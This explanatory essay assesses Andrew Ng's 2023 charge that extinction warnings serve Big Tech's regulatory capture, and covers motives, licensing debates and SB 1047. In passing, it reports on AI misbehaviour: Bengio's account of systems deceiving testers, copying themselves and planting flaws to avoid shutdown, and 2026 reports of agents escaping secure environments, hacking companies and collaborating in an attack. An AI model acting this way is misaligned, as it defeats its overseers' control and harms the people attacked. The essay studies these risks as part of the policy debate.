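# Andrew Ng's 2023 claim that fears of AI extinction serve regulatory capture by large technology companies

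## What Ng claimed in October 2023

Andrew Ng is a computer scientist at Stanford University who co-founded Google Brain, Google's former deep-learning research team, and the online-course company Coursera. He also runs AI Fund, which invests in AI start-ups, and DeepLearning.AI, which teaches AI. In an interview published by the Australian Financial Review on 30 October 2023, Ng said that some large technology companies were creating fear of human extinction from AI, and that lobbyists were using it to seek laws that would hurt open-source competitors.

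Ng alleged regulatory capture, which is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from an industry's influence on policymakers. In this debate, extinction risk means the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans, either because people misuse it or because they lose control of it. Whether companies had selfish reasons to talk about that risk is a separate question from whether the risk is real, because whether a warning is true doesn't depend on the motive for giving it.

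### The warnings of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI and a former student of Ng's, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery of IBM and the psychologist Gary Marcus (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Altman told Senator John Kennedy that he would create a federal agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw licences from developers that broke safety standards, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023).

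Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement for people to sign. The *Statement on AI Risk* reads, in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The first signatories listed are two academics, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, followed by the heads of three leading AI companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed, as CIO Dive reported, but nobody from Amazon did. The statement does not propose a law. Altman had asked for licensing earlier and separately, though critics soon linked the two.

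One of them did so within a day. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the fast.ai website, argued that the industry leaders who had signed were best placed to use AI to gather wealth and power, and that the regulations they wanted would "further cement their power". Ng's suspicion in October was therefore not new, but his standing in the field and his blunt wording gave it a much larger audience.

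The interview also appeared on the same Monday that President Biden issued an executive order on AI, according to TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*. Under the order's compute threshold, developers who used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model had to tell the government and share the results of safety tests. The order did not require a licence, so Ala Shaabana, co-founder of a foundation for open AI development, overstated it in telling TechNewsWorld that companies would have to get their training approved.

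### The interview

Ng's central accusation was that some large companies wanted to avoid competition from open-source developers, and were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" for that reason. He said the fear had become "a weapon for lobbyists" who wanted legislation "very damaging to the open-source community". Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023) included both statements, and most other reports of the interview repeated them.

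SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) also quoted Ng as calling a licensing requirement for AI a "massively, colossally dumb idea", a policy that "would crush innovation". He thought it came from combining two bad ideas, that AI could make humans extinct and that governments should impose burdensome licensing. In remarks that appear in 80 Level's *Google Brain Founder*, he said there was a "standard regulatory capture playbook" from other industries and that he would hate to see it succeed in AI.

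Ng acknowledged that AI had caused harm, asked for more transparency from technology companies and said that thoughtful regulation would be much better than none. But given where many countries were heading with regulation, he thought "we'd be better off with no regulation than what we're getting".

The word "lying", which did much to spread the story, comes from headline writers and does not appear in any of these quotations. 80 Level used it in its headline. Business Insider's headline refers to "inflating fears", but the summary below it still describes Big Tech as "lying about some AI risks", and a copy of the same report has the "lying" headline in its web address. The distinction matters because lying means asserting what one does not believe, whereas a company can create fear by loudly and often repeating something its managers believe. In the quotations, Ng imputes a commercial motive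 but does not claim that anyone privately thought the danger was false.

Ng did not name a company, as Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) pointed out, so his claim is harder to test. By "large tech companies" he might have meant Google and Microsoft, or he might also have meant OpenAI and Anthropic, which were far smaller but whose chief executives had signed the extinction statement. He could hardly have meant Meta, which was giving its models away and whose chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, sided with him.

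### Capture, licences and open models

George Stigler's 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* is the classic description of the playbook Ng mentioned. Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, treated regulation as something firms obtain from politicians in return for votes and money, whereas economists had mostly treated it as a cure for market failure that the state imposed on unwilling firms. Only the state can hand out subsidies, fix prices by law or forbid newcomers to enter a trade. The few firms in an industry organise to get these favours because each has a great deal at stake, while the many consumers each lose a little and most never notice. Stigler predicted that any industry with enough political power would use the state to control entry, and he looked for evidence in occupational licensing and in the weight limits that American states set for trucks, which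 competed with the railways.

The modern definition is broader. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define regulation as captured when an industry, through its own efforts, consistently turns it away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. This includes capture by over-regulation, in which established firms back strict rules that keep new competitors out, as Stigler described and Ng alleged. It also includes capture by under-regulation, in which an industry gets rules weakened, delayed or blocked. Under this definition, harm to small developers is not enough to prove capture, because the public interest might justify it. A licence that shuts out small laboratories might serve the public if AI posed a serious danger, but would not if the danger were minor. Ng's charge of capture therefore relies on his view that the danger is negligible,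 although his charge about motives does not.

Licensing here means requiring a developer to get government permission before training or releasing a model. A duty to report is weaker, since the developer can go ahead without waiting for an answer. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, are public. Participants in this debate usually call such models "open source", although strict definitions of that term also require openness about how the developer trained the model.

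Open models threaten companies that charge for access to closed ones. In May 2023 a leaked memo, which TechNewsWorld attributes to a Google researcher, warned that open-source AI "has been quietly eating our lunch". Licensing also burdens open models more than closed ones. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can monitor its users and switch the model off if it loses its licence. A developer who has published the weights can do neither, because the copies are already on other people's machines. Any licence that requires continuing control would therefore effectively ban the open release of models large enough to be covered by the rule.

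### Ng's letters before and after

Ng's regular letters in The Batch, DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, are more careful than the interview. In June 2023, a week after the extinction statement, he wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he respected Hinton and Bengio but could not see how AI would lead to extinction, and he promised to talk to people who thought it could. Citing an article in The Atlantic, he also worried that regulators who spent their time on far-fetched dangers would neglect privacy, transparency and antitrust rules, which would be less convenient for technology firms. So in June he suspected that the fear of extinction helped companies escape regulation, whereas by October he was saying that they used it to obtain regulation. A company could want both fewer rules on its data and more on its rivals, but evidence that it wants one doesn't show that it wants the other.

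Ng published the results of those conversations five days before the interview, in a letter titled *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* in the 25 October issue of The Batch (2023). He reported that people had described two routes to extinction. A malicious person might use AI to build a bioweapon, or an AI system might wipe humans out inadvertently, as humans have done to other species. He found the arguments vague. He wrote that they came down to "it could happen", and that he could no more disprove them than he could prove that radio signals from Earth would not attract murderous aliens.

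The letter is milder than the interview about motives. In it, Ng did not doubt that many of the people who were worried were sincere. He listed three groups with a financial reason to spread fear: individuals who earn speaking fees, nonprofits that raise money and legislators who attract campaign contributions. Companies appear only a few lines later, where "some lobbyists for large companies" are trying to persuade policymakers that AI is dangerous enough to need licences. The letter therefore describes lobbyists using a fear that has several sources, whereas the interview describes companies creating it. If a financial interest is a reason for suspicion, it also counts against Ng, because his own businesses depend on enthusiasm for AI. His example of harm, school students whom talk of extinction had made apprehensive about the field, came from a company in AI Fund's portfolio.

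Ng repeated the charge in mid-November in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), writing that some companies, nonprofits and individuals were "exaggerating AI risks" and that this gave legislators cover to restrict open source. But he also reported that few of the senior US officials he had met took extinction seriously, which complicated his account. The topic tended to produce eye-rolls. The officials worried about disinformation, and one faction wanted to slow open source down to keep it from America's adversaries. If that was right, the main pressure on open models in Washington came from rivalry between states. Ng thought the EU was more concerned about extinction.

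Ng came closest to clarifying the interview in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter of October 2024 that The Batch (2024) also published at Halloween. He withdrew nothing he had said in the interview, and repeated that companies training large models had pushed governments to burden their competitors. He added that some entrepreneurs talked up the danger to impress investors, since a technology that could destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". But he conceded that the motives behind any particular person's actions "are hard to guess", and said he preferred to argue about the effects of policies.

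### The alternative he proposed

Ng set out his policy views most fully in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, which he prepared for the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, a closed-door meeting with senators that AI Fund dates to 6 December 2023. The statement distinguishes a technology, such as the electric motor, from its applications, such as a blender or a car. Ng argued that governments regulate cars and medical devices but do not regulate motors by horsepower, so they should not regulate AI models by the computation used to train them, as Biden's order had begun to do. He also said that large companies were hyping up fear to get licensing or heavy reporting requirements that would "pull up the ladder" behind them.

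Ng proposed regulating AI in tiers based on what an application does and how many people it reaches, instead of by thresholds on computation. A chatbot with 100 million users would face stricter rules than a research project with 100, and the largest platforms would have to open themselves to regulators, academics and journalists. These rules would burden big companies first, which is the opposite of regulatory capture through over-regulation. However, the number of users is a poor guide to the risk of a bioweapon attack, which Ng also discussed, because an attack needs only one capable user. He answered that laboratory work would remain hard even with AI's help, and that government agencies should get funding to study such scenarios step by step.

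He gave an example of the method. Over the next 100 years, he put the chance that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity at under 0.1 percent, the chance that other AI systems fail to stop it at under 1 percent, and the chance that it gains the means at under 1 percent. The product is:

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or one in ten million.

At that rate, extinction from this cause would happen about once in a billion years. Ng called the figures hypothetical and some of his assumptions debatable. The result depends on those inputs. With 10 percent at every step, it would be one in a thousand. Each probability also has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened, and a system able to go rogue undetected might also be good at obtaining weapons. The calculation leaves out deliberate misuse, which Ng himself thought was the danger that most deserved study.

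His low figure for the opening step had some experimental support. In *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, written the week after the forum, Ng described giving GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, a function that would supposedly start a nuclear war. He told the model to reduce carbon emissions and pointed out that humans were their biggest cause. Over many attempts, it never called the function and instead chose options such as a publicity campaign. The test covered only one model in 2023, so it is weak evidence about models built over the next century.

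### Five premises and two versions

Taken together, the interview and the letters contain an argument with five premises:

1. Some large firms gain if the law restricts open-weight models.
2. Those firms spread fear of extinction for that reason.
3. The fear is unfounded.
4. The fear moves lawmakers towards licensing.
5. Licensing would crush open source and innovation.

The premises need different kinds of evidence. Premise 1 is about market interests, and the leaked memo lends it some support. Premise 2 is about what people intend, so a plausible incentive is not enough to establish it. Premise 3 is about the technology alone, so evidence about a company's motives cannot settle it. Premise 4 is about legislators, and Ng's own report of officials rolling their eyes counts against it, at least for the United States. Whether premise 5 is true depends on how a law is drafted, because requiring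 a licence for every model would be very different from requiring one only for a few frontier models, those among the most capable of their time.

Ng's wording can also be read as either of two charges. In the strong version, companies invented the fear. The interview's phrase "creating fear" suggests this version, and Hinton attacked it when he replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. In the weak version, lobbyists exploit a fear that other people hold sincerely, which is close to what Ng had written on 25 October. The weak version could be true even if Hinton and Bengio are sincere and premise 3 is false, because a company can use a sincere and well-founded fear to get a badly drawn law.

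## Whether companies invented or inflated the fear

### What closed companies had to lose

The best-known evidence that open models threatened large companies is a Google memo leaked in May 2023. Patel and Ahmad (2023) verified the memo and published it through the consulting firm SemiAnalysis as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Fortune (2023) identified the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer. Sernau thought that neither company had a moat, meaning an advantage that keeps competitors away.

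Sernau's reasoning started from costs. In early March 2023, someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had not meant to release to the public. Outsiders began adapting it with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of changes to a model instead of retraining all its parameters. Researchers at Berkeley built a chatbot called Koala for $100, and in their tests people preferred it to ChatGPT, or had no preference, more than half the time. Another group built a chatbot called Vicuna for $300, partly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Sernau wrote that open developers were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He asked who would pay for a restricted Google product if a free one was just as good.

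These small sums covered only the adaptation. Meta had already paid to train LLaMA, and OpenAI had paid to train the model whose conversations went into Vicuna. A company that sells access to a closed model therefore bears the full cost of training, while a rival can get close to the same result for almost nothing. A law against releasing the weights of capable models would remove much of that competition, so premise 1 is correct that some large firms would benefit from such a law.

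But having a motive is different from acting on it. Sernau wanted Google to work with open-source developers and publish the weights of some of its smaller models. He did not suggest lobbying. Patel and Ahmad also pointed out that he was giving one employee's opinion, and they disagreed with it.

The companies' more recent behaviour is mixed. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed it and Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined. All three still depended on selling access to closed models, so companies with the same commercial interest took opposite public positions. Signing a letter commits a company to little, though, and its lobbyists may ask for something else in private.

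### The replies to Ng

The dispute over premise 2, that firms spread the fear for commercial reasons, began the day before Ng's interview appeared. On Sunday 29 October 2023 LeCun wrote on X that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei were "doing massive corporate lobbying". He warned that if their "fearmongering campaigns" succeeded, a few companies would control AI. Two days later Hassabis, responding to LeCun rather than Ng, denied that Google DeepMind wanted regulatory capture. NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim* reported that he described three kinds of risk to worry about: near-term harms such as misinformation, misuse by bad actors, and the longer-term difficulty of controlling very capable systems. He wanted to discuss the last well before it became urgent. His denial is weak evidence, since he would have made it whether or not the charge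 was true, and DeepMind was then advising the British government ahead of its AI summit.

Hinton's reply counts for more because he had given up his job at Google so that he could speak freely about the threat of extinction. He wrote that Ng was calling the idea "a big-tech conspiracy", and that his own departure did not fit that theory. If Google had wanted to create fear of extinction, it would have had good reason to let one of the field's most famous scientists spread it while he worked there.

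The fear is decades older than Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, which also counts against the strong version of Ng's charge, that companies invented it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote for the same Senate forum as Ng. His *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) quotes a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

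LeCun's answer to Hinton is consistent with the weak version of the claim, that lobbyists exploit a sincere fear. LeCun said Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models, Business Insider reported. By saying "inadvertently," he accepted that Hinton meant what he said. But Hinton's sincerity doesn't refute the weak version, because a lobbyist can quote a respected scientist without that scientist's help or approval. Hinton's resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but little evidence of what any company's lobbyists did with his warnings.

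Musk disagreed with Ng about whom regulation would burden. In a comment that SiliconANGLE reported, he said the risk came from "giant supercomputer clusters that cost billions of dollars", not from small start-ups in garages. A law that covered only such clusters would not apply directly to most small developers, but it would still affect those who relied on a large company's model if it stopped that company from releasing it. The developers in Sernau's memo, for example, were working with a model that Meta had trained.

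Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal and an adviser to the AI Now Institute, called belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" that Big Tech was using to promote its products and strengthen its position. She and other critics thought that talk of hypothetical risks distracted from copyright theft and lost jobs. Their argument is closer to Ng's complaint of June 2023, that the fear helps companies avoid rules, than to what he said in October.

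In September 2026, in a departure much like Hinton's, Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned publicly and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. In this case, at least, the warning was a commercial nuisance to the company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* quoted a spokesperson's reassurance that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about "unprecedented risks".

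### What technology executives said in public

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, tested premise 2 in The Obsolete Newsletter in December 2024. He reasoned that if talk of extinction served big technology companies, their leaders should be among its loudest promoters. He compared public statements by the heads of the largest technology companies, including Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Nvidia and Google, with those of the leaders of the main AI laboratories.

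Musk was the only serving head of a very large firm who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly everything. When Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped, and Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. Tim Cook of Apple called for regulation without answering the question about extinction. Sundar Pichai of Google was a partial exception because he named losing control of the technology as a possible downside.

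Lovely also retold a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting, hoping to get him to tone down his warnings about AI. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with it. He evidently expected fear of AI to lead to rules he would dislike.

The record of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is harder to interpret. In February 2015, before he co-founded the company, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* does not mention extinction. Lovely attributed the change mainly to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators as OpenAI grew, though he allowed that Altman might have changed his mind. A reader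 objected that the pattern also fits a man who emphasized the danger while doing so attracted money and stopped once safety conflicted with profit. Lovely largely agreed, but guessed that Altman had believed what he wrote in 2015.

The survey is good evidence against a common Big Tech campaign, but weaker evidence against Ng's actual claim that *some* companies were creating fear. A chief executive's interviews also don't show what the company's lobbyists say to a senator's staff. Lovely did quote someone who had discussed the subject privately with "basically everyone relevant" and thought the concern was usually genuine, but this person was anonymous and worked for an AI company.

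The mood has also changed since 2024. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported that the chief executives of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown after Coxon's resignation. Lila Ibrahim, a DeepMind executive who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, put the chance of extinction at "not zero" in an interview, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026), and thought it would be irresponsible not to discuss it. But Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that Amodei had changed the subject when a television interviewer asked whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans.

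### The split over Anthropic

Ng's October 2023 letter in The Batch could leave readers thinking that nonprofits worried about AI and corporate lobbyists were part of one movement. They looked like allies that year because the heads of three leading AI companies had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk.

On 18 November 2026 the same nonprofit organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public attack on one of those companies, Anthropic. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, while warning that it could escape human control. They also say that Anthropic uses "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, and has "lobbied for self-serving regulation". Anthropic's shares began trading the next day. The sale raised more than $81 billion, and the statement had over 1,000 signatures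 within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

The signatories had little else in common. They included Soares and the founders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which distributes open models, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, warning against any company that comes to believe "its own dominance is the greater good".

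So safety advocates and AI companies were not a single bloc in 2026. That doesn't show how closely they worked together in 2023, and the statement criticizes only one company. The statement also supports part of Ng's case, because people who take extinction seriously were accusing a company of profiting from its reputation for caution, as the investor David Sacks had done from the opposite side of the debate in Fortune (2026). Hendrycks's phrase also suggests a possibility missing from both of Ng's versions, that a company's managers may believe their own warnings and reach the self-serving conclusion that the safest course is for them to win.

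The accusers disagreed with Ng about the danger itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quoted Anthropic's head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10 percent. The institute thought the warnings were correct rather than advertising, and that Anthropic was behaving as though they were wrong.

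### Motive and truth

Anyone who discounts companies' warnings because the companies have something to gain should discount Ng's reassurance for the same reason. Besides AI Fund and DeepLearning.AI, Ng had founded Landing AI, which develops AI for manufacturers (Vara, 2018, *Q&A*). Businesses that build on AI benefit from cheap models and suffer if the public fears the technology. Ng's plan to regulate applications according to their number of users would cover his start-ups' products, but would leave most of them alone while they had few users.

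LeCun worked for Meta, which Sernau called "the one clear winner" from open models because outsiders were improving its technology for free. Nvidia, whose chief executive led the 2026 letter, makes most of the chips used to train large models and gains when more people build such models.

The people who warn have interests too. Bengio and Russell study how to control AI, and both asked for more research on it. Hinton's warnings are harder to explain by his salary, although Ng would point out that fame can bring speaking fees. Companies can also use warnings to ask for things other than licences. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, criticised a letter in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others warned of AI-enabled cyberattacks and called for more government investment in defence.

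None of these interests makes a claim false. Suppose that someone starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that AI poses a grave danger, and then hears a company warn about it. If the company would have given the warning with 90 percent probability whether or not the danger was real, the warning carries no information and the listener should stay at 10 percent. If it would have warned with 90 percent probability in a dangerous world but only 30 percent in a safe one, the chance rises to

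(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25.

The figures are invented, but they show how a profit motive makes a company's warning less informative, and at worst uninformative. The warning would lower the estimate below 10 percent only if the company were *more* likely to warn when there was no danger, and a profit motive alone gives no reason to expect that. The same applies to reassurance from people who would offer it whether or not there was danger. Whether extinction is a serious risk has to be decided on other evidence.

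### Whether the fear is unfounded

Ng's main argument for premise 3 was that the paths to extinction people had described to him were vague and impossible to disprove. In his Senate statement, he explained the fear with Daniel Kahneman's finding that people overestimate the probability of disasters they can picture vividly. He also pointed out that earlier general-purpose technologies had caused alarm that proved unjustified.

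Ng's complaint that the extinction claim is vague is fair, but a claim that nobody can disprove may still be true. His argument shows that the claim needs support, but not how much support a government should wait for before acting. The argument is also hard to reconcile with his own estimate of one in ten million, which he reached by dividing the scenario into steps that people can study.

In *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, Ng applied Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the gain from speeding up one part of a task, to bioweapons. If AI helps with a step that takes 10 percent of the effort, at least 90 percent of the effort remains. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument depends on AI helping with only a few steps. Ng accepted that the danger would be greater if models revealed specialised procedures not publicly known.

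In the same letter he drew a broad conclusion from his experiment with GPT-4, which never called the function that would supposedly start a nuclear war. He wrote that current models were smart enough to know that they should obey the law and avoid harm, so the chance that one would wipe people out by accident seemed "vanishingly small". But his experiment tested whether a chatbot would choose an obviously monstrous option when offered one, and the people he was arguing against were mostly worried about other failures.

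Two of them submitted statements to the same forum. *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) described three ways an AI system could acquire harmful goals. A person might tell it to preserve itself above all else. Developers might fail to instil the goals they intended, because nobody knew how to do so reliably. Or, since training rewards behaviour that people approve of, a capable system might come to value the reward itself and take control from its operators to secure it. Such a system could deceive people, copy itself to other computers and plant security flaws to avoid being shut down. Ng's test could not have detected most of this, because a system that had learned to deceive its testers would also have refused to start a nuclear war.

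Russell stressed how little developers understand their own systems. Language models learn to imitate people, so they may pick up human goals, and nobody can look inside a model to see what its goals are. He added that an AI system would not need a body to do great harm, since it could already send email, hire people, and buy goods and services, including DNA synthesis.

Both statements partly answer Ng's complaint that he had heard only "it could happen", because they name mechanisms. But neither gives a probability or explains every step from those mechanisms to human extinction. Bengio acknowledged that people can be only so confident about dangers that researchers have not reproduced in a laboratory. He still thought catastrophe was a distinct possibility, and he put the burden of proof on the developer, as with a new drug. Most of the dispute over premise 3 is about who should bear that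 burden. Ng wanted evidence of danger before governments restricted the technology, while Bengio and Russell wanted evidence of safety before companies released it.

Their proposals are also relevant to the charge that they were helping large companies. Bengio wanted a regulator, rather than a company's chief executive, to decide whether a powerful model could be released openly. LeCun feared this kind of restriction, and a lobbyist for a closed AI company would welcome it. But the lobbyist would oppose two of Bengio's other proposals, which were to let regulators switch off the largest companies' systems and to set up several government-funded, non-profit laboratories so that no single company would be far ahead.

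Russell proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including breaking into other computer systems. AI agents crossed that line in 2026. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies, and that OpenAI's agents had communicated and collaborated before attacking Hugging Face in July.

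These incidents undermine Ng's assurance that models obey the law by default, at least for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The collaboration at OpenAI also raises doubt about the second step of his estimate, in which he gave less than a 1 percent chance that other leading systems would fail to stop a rogue one. Agents that work together can't be counted on to stop each other from misbehaving, although agents from a single company are a weaker test of this than systems from rival companies.

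Breaking into a company's computers is far easier than destroying humanity, and an agent can do it without any goal that involves killing people. Still, the incidents show that capable systems can cross a boundary their developers thought was secure, which is a necessary step in most of the scenarios Bengio and Russell described. Premise 3 therefore looks weaker than it did in 2023, but nobody has shown how likely the remaining steps are.

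## Whether licensing and safety laws would shield large companies

### Fixed costs and open weights

Ng argues that fear of extinction moves lawmakers towards licensing, and that licensing would crush open source and innovation. The second premise relies on the cost of compliance, because lawyers, documents and audits cost roughly the same whatever the size of the firm. If a safety law cost every developer $2 million a year, for example, a firm with revenue of $1 billion would pay 0.2 percent of it, while a start-up with revenue of $4 million would pay half. If enough start-ups gave up, the large firm might profit from the law, because the customers it gained could be worth more than the $2 million.

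Now suppose the law includes a sentence exempting firms with revenue below $500 million. The start-up pays nothing and the billion-dollar firm still pays 0.2 percent of its revenue, so the law slightly favours the start-up. Among firms that aren't exempt, larger ones still have an advantage, since a firm with revenue of $500 million pays 0.4 percent and one with $50 billion pays 0.004 percent.

An exemption for small firms does not fully protect open-weight models. Testing a model before release costs open and closed developers about the same, but open developers can't meet a duty to control a model after release, because the published copies are out of their hands and users can remove the safeguards. Such a duty could hurt even exempt firms if it led a large company to stop publishing the model they build on.

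### Which companies wanted licences

Altman and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, both asked for licences in 2023. Nine days after Altman's Senate testimony, Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which proposed licences for the most capable models and for the data centres that run them. So Ng was right that some large companies wanted licensing. However, in *Governance of superintelligence*, published that same month, OpenAI's leaders wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a high capability threshold without licences or audits.

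Other companies made different proposals. Anthropic suggested in June 2023 that developers register large training runs in advance. Google told the US Commerce Department that it preferred dividing regulation among existing agencies to creating a single AI regulator. IBM, whose Christina Montgomery had testified beside Altman, opposed licensing and wanted governments to regulate particular uses of AI.

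Altman later changed his position. On 8 May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful models would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. This is some evidence against Ng's theory, because OpenAI had more reason than in 2023 to want protection from open competitors. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released an open-weight model close to OpenAI's best that January. But Washington had also become hostile to AI regulation, so OpenAI may have dropped the request only because it was unlikely to succeed.

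### California's SB 1047

The first big test of how companies would respond to an actual bill was California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, passed the state Senate 32 to 1 in its original form. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), opens with a statement by current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who warned of risks up to human extinction. Fear of extinction had therefore reached lawmakers, as Ng said it would, but it came from these employees, and several of the companies opposed the bill.

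The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training both took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered versions of those models that someone else had fine-tuned, meaning trained further on new data, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm". The listed harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, but not extinction. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

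The bill also required yearly outside audits from 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. It did not require a licence. The developer assessed the risk itself and had up to 30 days after release to send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance. The attorney general could sue if the assessment was careless, and the penalty for a first violation that caused harm could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training.

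Although the bill did not exempt firms by revenue, its $100 million training-cost condition had much the same effect. The $2 million compliance cost in the earlier illustration would add at most 2 percent to the cost of training a covered model. An extra $2 million is unlikely to put a start-up out of business if it can spend $100 million on one training run.

Ng objected in The Batch in June 2024 that the bill could make the builders of large models liable for how others used them. After the veto, an unsigned article in the same newsletter, *Innovation Can't Win*, added that requiring a "kill switch" would be a problem for open-weight models, which anyone could modify and run anywhere. But the final text required a developer to shut down only the copies it controlled, not those that others had downloaded. The article also treated the thresholds for computation and cost as alternatives, which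 made the bill seem broader than it was.

The objection about liability was stronger. The bill required a developer to take reasonable care that copies and some modified versions of its model would not cause critical harm, and to consider in its testing what might happen if users removed the safeguards. A closed developer could keep improving its safeguards after release, while an open developer had to be confident beforehand. The bill would therefore have burdened open releases more than closed ones, though only for very large models. Meta's largest open model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train and would have fallen below the threshold.

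### What the opposition shows

Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that OpenAI was among the Silicon Valley opponents of California's AI bill. Google and Meta also opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government, while Meta was worried about open models. Anthropic asked for changes in July 2024 and got many of them. In August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain.

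SB 1047 would have done little to shield these companies from small competitors, because it put its costs on the largest developers and left small ones alone. A company might want a federal licence that its rivals would struggle to get and still oppose a state law that exposed it to lawsuits. OpenAI's opposition is therefore good evidence that it didn't welcome every kind of safety regulation, but only weak evidence about why it had wanted licensing a year earlier. Meta's opposition is even weaker evidence about Ng's theory, since he could hardly have had Meta in mind.

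Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, which is close to Ng's view that governments should regulate applications. His first objection, though, is at odds with what Ng wanted, because a law that covered dangerous small models would apply to start-ups and open-source projects that SB 1047 did not cover.

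### The laws that passed

Three states have since passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

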